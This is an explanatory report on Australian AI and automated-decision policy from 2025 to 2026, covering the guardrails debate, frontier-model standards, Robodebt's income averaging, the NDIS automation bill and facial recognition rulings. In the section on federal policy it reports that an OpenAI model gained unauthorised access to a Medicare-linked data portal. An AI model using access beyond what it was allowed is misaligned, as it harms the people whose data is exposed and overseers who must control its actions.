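The strongest official opposition came from the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser. In its interim report of August 2025, the commission predicted that AI would raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over a decade, and warned that poorly designed regulation could reduce the gains. Pollock (2025) reported in *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption* that the commission wanted governments to regulate outcomes through existing laws and institutions. It also recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until reviews of existing law were complete.

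HTI replied in September 2025, but Farthing was not an author. In *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025) objected that the Commission had put the benefits of AI at $116 billion over ten years without a comparable estimate of the harm. Australians lost more than $2 billion to scams in 2024, and losses rose by over 25% in the first four months of 2025, so they suggested that AI might be adding about $500 million a year to these losses. They also pointed to Robodebt, which was supposed to save $1.7 billion but led to payouts of $2.4 billion.

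These numbers show that harm can be expensive, but not that the guardrails would prevent much of it. The scam estimate attributes the whole increase to AI, and criminals are unlikely to comply with a duty to keep records. Robodebt did not use AI, as the authors acknowledged. They had better grounds for complaining that the Commission had neglected who would receive the gains. The Treasurer had asked the Commission, in instructions reproduced in its *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), to consider the distribution of benefits among households where possible.

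The two sides agreed that regulation should be in proportion to risk and that existing law should be examined for gaps. Davis, Santow and others at HTI also wrote a paper with the e61 Institute, an economic research group. In it, Brennan, Gibbons and colleagues concluded that technology-neutral regulation gives businesses more lasting certainty than rules specific to AI. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether high-risk AI also needs a framework law, and whether the government should prepare one while it looks for gaps or afterwards.

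One argument for not waiting is that most existing law helps people only after they have been harmed and have found out why, while the guardrails would require testing and notice beforehand. The 2024 submission's best-known example of a gap supports its case less well, because stronger privacy law would close that gap without any guardrails. Meta had let European users opt out of having their data train its AI, but did not offer Australians the same choice because no Australian law required it.

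Cost is a particular worry for small businesses. The 2024 submission said small and medium-sized businesses make up around 95% of all Australian businesses. Farthing and her co-authors replied that the guardrails would probably not apply to common uses such as data entry, marketing automation and fraud detection, and asked for official guidance and support. Fraud detection is a doubtful example. Davis and his co-authors later described a Dutch government system whose false accusations of childcare fraud affected 35,000 families.

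A different objection is that one set of duties cannot suit both a credit-scoring tool and the most advanced AI. The Gradient Institute (2025), an Australian research organisation, made a related argument against the Productivity Commission, that conventional regulation can work for some AI but not for advanced general-purpose systems, whose abilities are hard to predict. The criticism also applies to the guardrails, under which developers are expected to manage the risks of particular uses. Farthing and her co-authors had named the institute among the specialists they wanted to consult about general-purpose AI, so they had left the question open.

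### Federal policy after the guardrails

The government did not follow the Senate committee, which had recommended a separate AI Act. Two Coalition senators on the committee, McGrath and Reynolds, had warned in their *Dissenting report* against rules that would limit AI's opportunities. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government dropped the mandatory guardrails and relied on existing law. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter, promised targeted new laws where needed. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its reply to the committee on 1 April 2026, more than a year after the committee had reported.

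Policy changed again on 15 July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national standards for AI in a speech at the University of Sydney. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that legislation was expected in early 2027. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would prepare it. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* describes strong copyright protection and mandatory requirements for large data centres, including for their energy and water use. These subjects are quite different from those of the 2024 guardrails. The government's other priorities that month were closer to HTI's programme of general law reform. The Attorney-General's Department listed further privacy reform, a digital duty of care for AI companies, and possible changes to consumer law.

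Both houses of Parliament agreed on 20 August to set up a joint committee on AI (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). In September OpenAI reported that in June one of its models had gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The committee wrote to Albanese in October. It wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report incidents and safety findings (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry the company would support mandatory reporting of such incidents.

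On 10 November Albanese announced a new regulator and binding safety standards for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), these companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that they would have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety frameworks. Later that month the joint committee published its final report, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* noted that none of them was yet law.

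The November plan revives several ideas from the guardrails, including outside testing and a regulator with power to punish breaches. But it regulates companies according to the kind of model they build, while the 2024 scheme was based on what a system could do to people. A retailer with a biased hiring tool, or a bank with an untested credit model, would have no new duties under the standards Albanese announced unless it also developed frontier AI.

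## Automated government decisions and facial recognition

The standards Albanese announced in November 2026 would do little about facial recognition or automated decision-making (ADM) by government, and the Human Technology Institute (HTI) has proposed specific rules for both. In ADM, a computer system makes, or materially shapes, a decision about a person. The system need not use AI. Robodebt, for example, relied on simple division.

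### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australians on unemployment benefits report their income every fortnight, and each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared these reports with tax office records, which often gave only a total for the year. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips or other proof, the system spread the tax office total evenly across the year and treated the average as the person's actual income in every fortnight.

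Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that a benefit pays $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and correctly claims the full benefit for the other 13. Her income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| For the 13 fortnights out of work | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
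| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $550 | $100 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $450 |
| Total debt | $0 | $5,850 |

She owes nothing, but the system bills her $5,850. Averaging works for people whose income hardly changes, but many people who claim benefits for part of a year do so because their income has changed.

The scheme was unlawful because the law based each payment on fortnightly income, and an annual average does not show what someone earned in a given fortnight. The government conceded this in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people it had billed. HTI usually says that Robodebt reversed the burden of proof by making people disprove debts the government had not explained. This fairly describes how it felt to receive a letter, but a clearer letter would not have made the debts lawful, because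 the government had no adequate evidence for them.

The scheme affected about half a million people, according to an article by Edward Santow and Sarah Sacher published by UTS (2026). The Royal Commission into the scheme reported in July 2023 and recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services (recommendation 17.1). Under that framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, and departments would explain their systems in plain language and release the business rules and algorithms for experts to examine. The commission also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decision-making, including for fairness and bias (recommendation 17.2).

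### HTI's model for government ADM

The Attorney-General's Department consulted on such a framework in late 2024. *Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government* (Sacher and Santow, 2025), HTI's response, made 22 recommendations. Farthing is not a named author, but the paper adapts the scope of the 2021 report she signed. Its proposed framework would cover decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect and in which automation plays a material part, whether or not it uses AI.

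Automation is probably material if an official relies on a key computer-generated figure, but probably not if the computer only displays documents for the official to read. Sacher and Santow also wanted to cover some actions that fall short of a decision, such as scoring job seekers on their likely employability, because the score affects how closely the government manages them. HTI again opposed blanket exemptions, including for police and defence bodies.

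They wanted to fix a problem the Full Federal Court had created in *Pintarich*, a 2018 tax case. A majority held that an automated letter from the tax office was not a "decision", because no official had gone through a mental process of deliberation. On that reasoning, automating more of a process may make its outcome harder to challenge in court. They wanted Parliament to amend the law so that automation would not count against something being a decision.

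Sacher and Santow would require agencies to ask whether to automate at all before asking how to do it safely. They would rule out systems that fail the proportionality test for limits on human rights, are likely to break the law, reduce accuracy, or cannot produce a plain-English explanation. A system using AI would also have to give the same result for the same facts over time, unless the change was an improvement. Every agency would have to complete an assessment based on one used in New South Wales, where officials refer high-risk AI systems to a committee of independent experts. That committee gives feedback and recommendations, while HTI's version would include independent approval.

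The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before Robodebt began, that income averaging did not fit the law, but officials went ahead anyway. A department willing to ignore its own lawyers could also fill in a questionnaire badly, so the outside approval is probably the most useful part of the assessment.

Once a system was running, the agency would have to tell people when automation had played a material part in a decision and how to challenge it. Anyone legally entitled to reasons could also get a technical explanation that an expert could check. Staff would need real power to reverse an automated decision. People would keep access to merits review wherever they would have had it for a human decision. In merits review, a new decision-maker considers whether the original decision was the correct or preferable one.

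Agencies would also have to look for errors and notify the people affected. In 2022, charities and other groups began reporting that refugees had lost a last-resort welfare payment without explanation. The payment system used the original expiry dates on their visas, although the law treated the visas as valid while renewals were pending. Some refugees could not afford food or medicine.

The submission is less clear about mistakes in a person's favour. It proposes that people should not be "held responsible" for errors that ADM materially caused, which could mean they keep any overpayment. HTI later cited an audit that estimated $3.67 billion in age pension overpayments and $1.33 billion in underpayments over three years. Software may not have caused all of these errors, but the amounts are large enough that Parliament would need to say when people must repay.

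### Fixed rules and discretion

The refugees' case involved a fixed rule that the system applied wrongly. HTI's main restriction concerns discretionary decisions, in which the law leaves an official to weigh the circumstances. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, illustrated the difference with an imaginary benefit. If the law gives the benefit to everyone listed as a citizen on a database, a computer can check the list at least as accurately as a person. But if the law gives it to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, someone has to judge that risk. A simple program may have no category for an unusual case, and a machine-learning system relies on patterns from other people's cases.

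Parliament could turn the second law into a fixed rule by defining the risk of poverty as having less than $5,000 in savings. The rule would miss some people, but Parliament would have chosen it openly. An agency that wrote the same rule into its software would have a legal problem, because it would no longer be using the judgment Parliament required.

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disability. A 2026 NDIS bill let the chief executive of the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) arrange for computers to take actions that involve discretion or evaluative judgment, or that depend on the decision-maker being satisfied of something. In a submission that Farthing did not co-author, Brennan and colleagues said they knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed this for discretionary decisions.

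In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised explanatory memorandum* (2026), the government's main argument was that the agency processed more than 660,000 claims a day and could not do this by hand. Computers already helped with many of these claims, so the bill would give existing practice an express legal basis. The government also argued that automation would treat similar cases consistently.

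For an evaluative decision, the chief executive would first have to publish a "standard operating procedure instrument". It would list circumstances that a computer can establish objectively, and the outcome that must follow from each. Every other case would go to a person. For example, the computer could approve a claim for assistive technology if the item was cheap, on an approved list and consistent with the person's existing plan.

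This example shows that the line between rules and discretion is less clear than it looks. The agency may pay a claim only if the chief executive is "satisfied" that someone made it properly, including on time. Being satisfied is legally a state of mind, but a computer can check whether a claim was on time by comparing two dates. A ban on automating any decision worded this way would stop a lot of harmless processing. HTI would have allowed Parliament to list objective steps like this one in the Act itself.

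Mistakenly approving a cheap wheelchair cushion does little harm, but an automatic refusal can leave someone without help because of a circumstance that nobody thought to list. Brennan and colleagues would therefore have allowed automated discretion only where it clearly benefited the person. They complained in May that all the government's examples were rejections. The assistive technology example in the August memorandum is an approval, but according to the memorandum, computers are also expected to reject claims that exceed a plan's funding limit.

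HTI's strongest objection was to how far automation could spread. The bill named four sections, mainly about claims and payments. The minister could add any other section of the Act by legislative instrument, and for evaluative decisions would only have to be satisfied that this was "appropriate". Parliament could scrutinise the minister's choice, but could not disallow the chief executive's instrument containing the rules. Santow and Sacher warned in their UTS article that computers could decide what support a person needs. The minister would first have to add the sections on new support plans, which the government said it had left out because the planning process was unfinished.

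Only the chief executive could replace a computer's decision with a better one, and they could not delegate that power. Brennan and colleagues expected long delays and feared that people would lose ordinary internal review, because the chief executive normally cannot review their own decisions. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing replied that the bill lifted that restriction for automated decisions and preserved other review rights. This addresses the legal concern about review better than the practical concern about delays, since one person cannot check many of 660,000 claims a day.

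Formal human involvement can also have little effect on a decision. The NDIA said its new tool for assessing support needs was "not an automated system", because trained assessors would conduct the interviews. But under the model announced in 2025, those assessors could not change the plan the tool generated and could only request another assessment. HTI considered this a clear case of ADM. A similar tool in aged care, whose results human assessors had to accept, had led to 834 requests for review by March 2026. Without the total number of assessments, this figure doesn't show how common such requests were, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating the tool.

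The government changed the bill so that the agency must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). An independent review of the whole package will follow in 2029. The department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists no further changes to automation, but does include a safeguard relevant to Robodebt. Before recovering a debt, the agency must explain why the debt exists and give the participant 28 days to respond.

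Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026). The government had made much less progress on the general framework that the Royal Commission recommended. At the end of May, Brennan and colleagues said it had published nothing about the framework since the consultation in late 2024. By 2024, federal statutes contained 46 provisions allowing computers to make decisions, with inconsistent safeguards. The NDIS legislation added more provisions before there were common rules for any of them.

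### Verification, identification and analysis

Facial verification checks whether a face matches one claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Facial identification searches for a face among many, as when a shop compares each customer with a list of banned people. Facial analysis estimates things about a person, such as their age or mood, without necessarily identifying them.

Identification produces more false matches because it makes more comparisons. Suppose a system wrongly matches two people once in every 10,000 comparisons. A shop that checks 5,000 customers against a list of 1,000 people makes five million comparisons, so it can expect about 500 false matches. An operator can require a closer match before the system raises an alert, but the system will then miss more people who are on the list.

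In 2021, Farthing and her colleagues proposed a moratorium on facial recognition in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, or where the risk to human rights was high, as in policing. The moratorium would have applied until there was legislation on biometric technology, and would not have covered uses such as unlocking a phone.

### The 2022 model law

HTI published a proposal for that legislation, *Facial Recognition Technology: Towards a Model Law*, in September 2022. Nicholas Davis, Lauren Perry and Santow wrote it, not Farthing. Under the proposal, an organisation developing or using facial recognition would first have to assess the risk to human rights. The organisation would consider where and how it would use the system, what the system does, how accurate it is, what decisions depend on it, and whether people can freely consent.

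The assessment would place each use at one of three levels. Base-level uses could go ahead if they met basic legal and technical requirements, and elevated-risk uses would need further safeguards. High-risk uses would be banned, with limited exceptions, including some police and national security work under special controls. Sacher and Santow later gave the example of software that purportedly detects a person's emotions or sexual orientation. They thought using it to make significant decisions about people would unjustifiably restrict human rights.

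For example, a bank might let new customers prove their identity by matching a selfie to a passport photo. The risk is fairly low if the system is accurate, customers agree to use it, and anyone can visit a branch instead. If the bank closes its branches, customers no longer have a free choice, and a false rejection could leave someone without an account. The same software would then need stronger safeguards, such as prompt review by a person. If the bank also analysed applicants' faces for signs of dishonesty and used the results to refuse accounts, the use would very likely be high-risk and banned.

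The bank could argue at each step that its use belonged one level lower. Classifying uses by context avoids banning useful technology, but it requires a regulator with the time and expertise to challenge such assessments.

### Facial verification in New South Wales

Farthing's own work on facial recognition at HTI dealt with facial verification, one of the less intrusive forms of the technology. In December 2023 she, Santow and Perry completed a study of its use in the New South Wales Government's digital identity scheme, which lets residents prove who they are online. They concluded that even this one-to-one matching needed strong controls, and focused on how the government should govern the system and train the staff who work with it.

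Staff training affects what happens when verification fails. A resident whose face has changed since their licence photo was taken needs a staff member who knows the system can be wrong and can check their identity another way. Otherwise, a software error could keep them from a government service they are entitled to use.

### Policing and shop security

Police can use facial identification to search for a suspect or a missing person much faster than by looking through photographs. Retailers want it to recognise people who repeatedly cause trouble. Bunnings, a hardware chain, said the same group of people caused about 70% of incidents in its stores, and some of those incidents were violent. A sign at the door does not stop someone who has already threatened a cashier, and staff cannot memorise hundreds of faces.

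HTI accepts that some such uses may be justified. It objects that the system must scan everyone, often without their knowledge, to find a few people, and may be less accurate for some groups than others. Sacher and Santow saw particular risks in policing, where a false match can lead to an arrest. To justify using the system, police or a retailer would therefore have to show that the benefit is large enough and that less intrusive measures would not work nearly as well.

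Australia still has no general law on facial recognition. Federal laws passed in 2023 and 2024 regulate government identity-matching services and accredited digital identity providers, and tightly restrict searches in those systems that compare one face against many. The main law for shops is the Privacy Act, which generally requires consent to collect biometric information. It has exceptions, including for some serious threats and unlawful activity.

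Two retailers have tested those exceptions. Bunnings scanned customers in more than 60 stores between 2018 and 2021 and compared them with a list of people it considered a risk. In November 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, found that this breached the Act. Bunnings sought merits review, and in February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal decided that the company had been entitled to use the technology to combat serious retail crime and protect people from violence. The tribunal still found that Bunnings had not told customers enough about the system and that its privacy practices were inadequate.

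Kmart used facial recognition in 28 stores between 2020 and 2022 to detect refund fraud. Kind found in September 2025 that this was also unlawful. Kmart had scanned everyone who entered, most of whom were not seeking a refund, and it had less intrusive ways to deal with the problem. Protecting staff from violence is a stronger reason for scanning customers than preventing refund fraud, so the Bunnings ruling does not necessarily help Kmart. But Kind decided the Kmart case before the tribunal rejected part of her reasoning on Bunnings, so it is now less clear when other retailers can lawfully scan customers.
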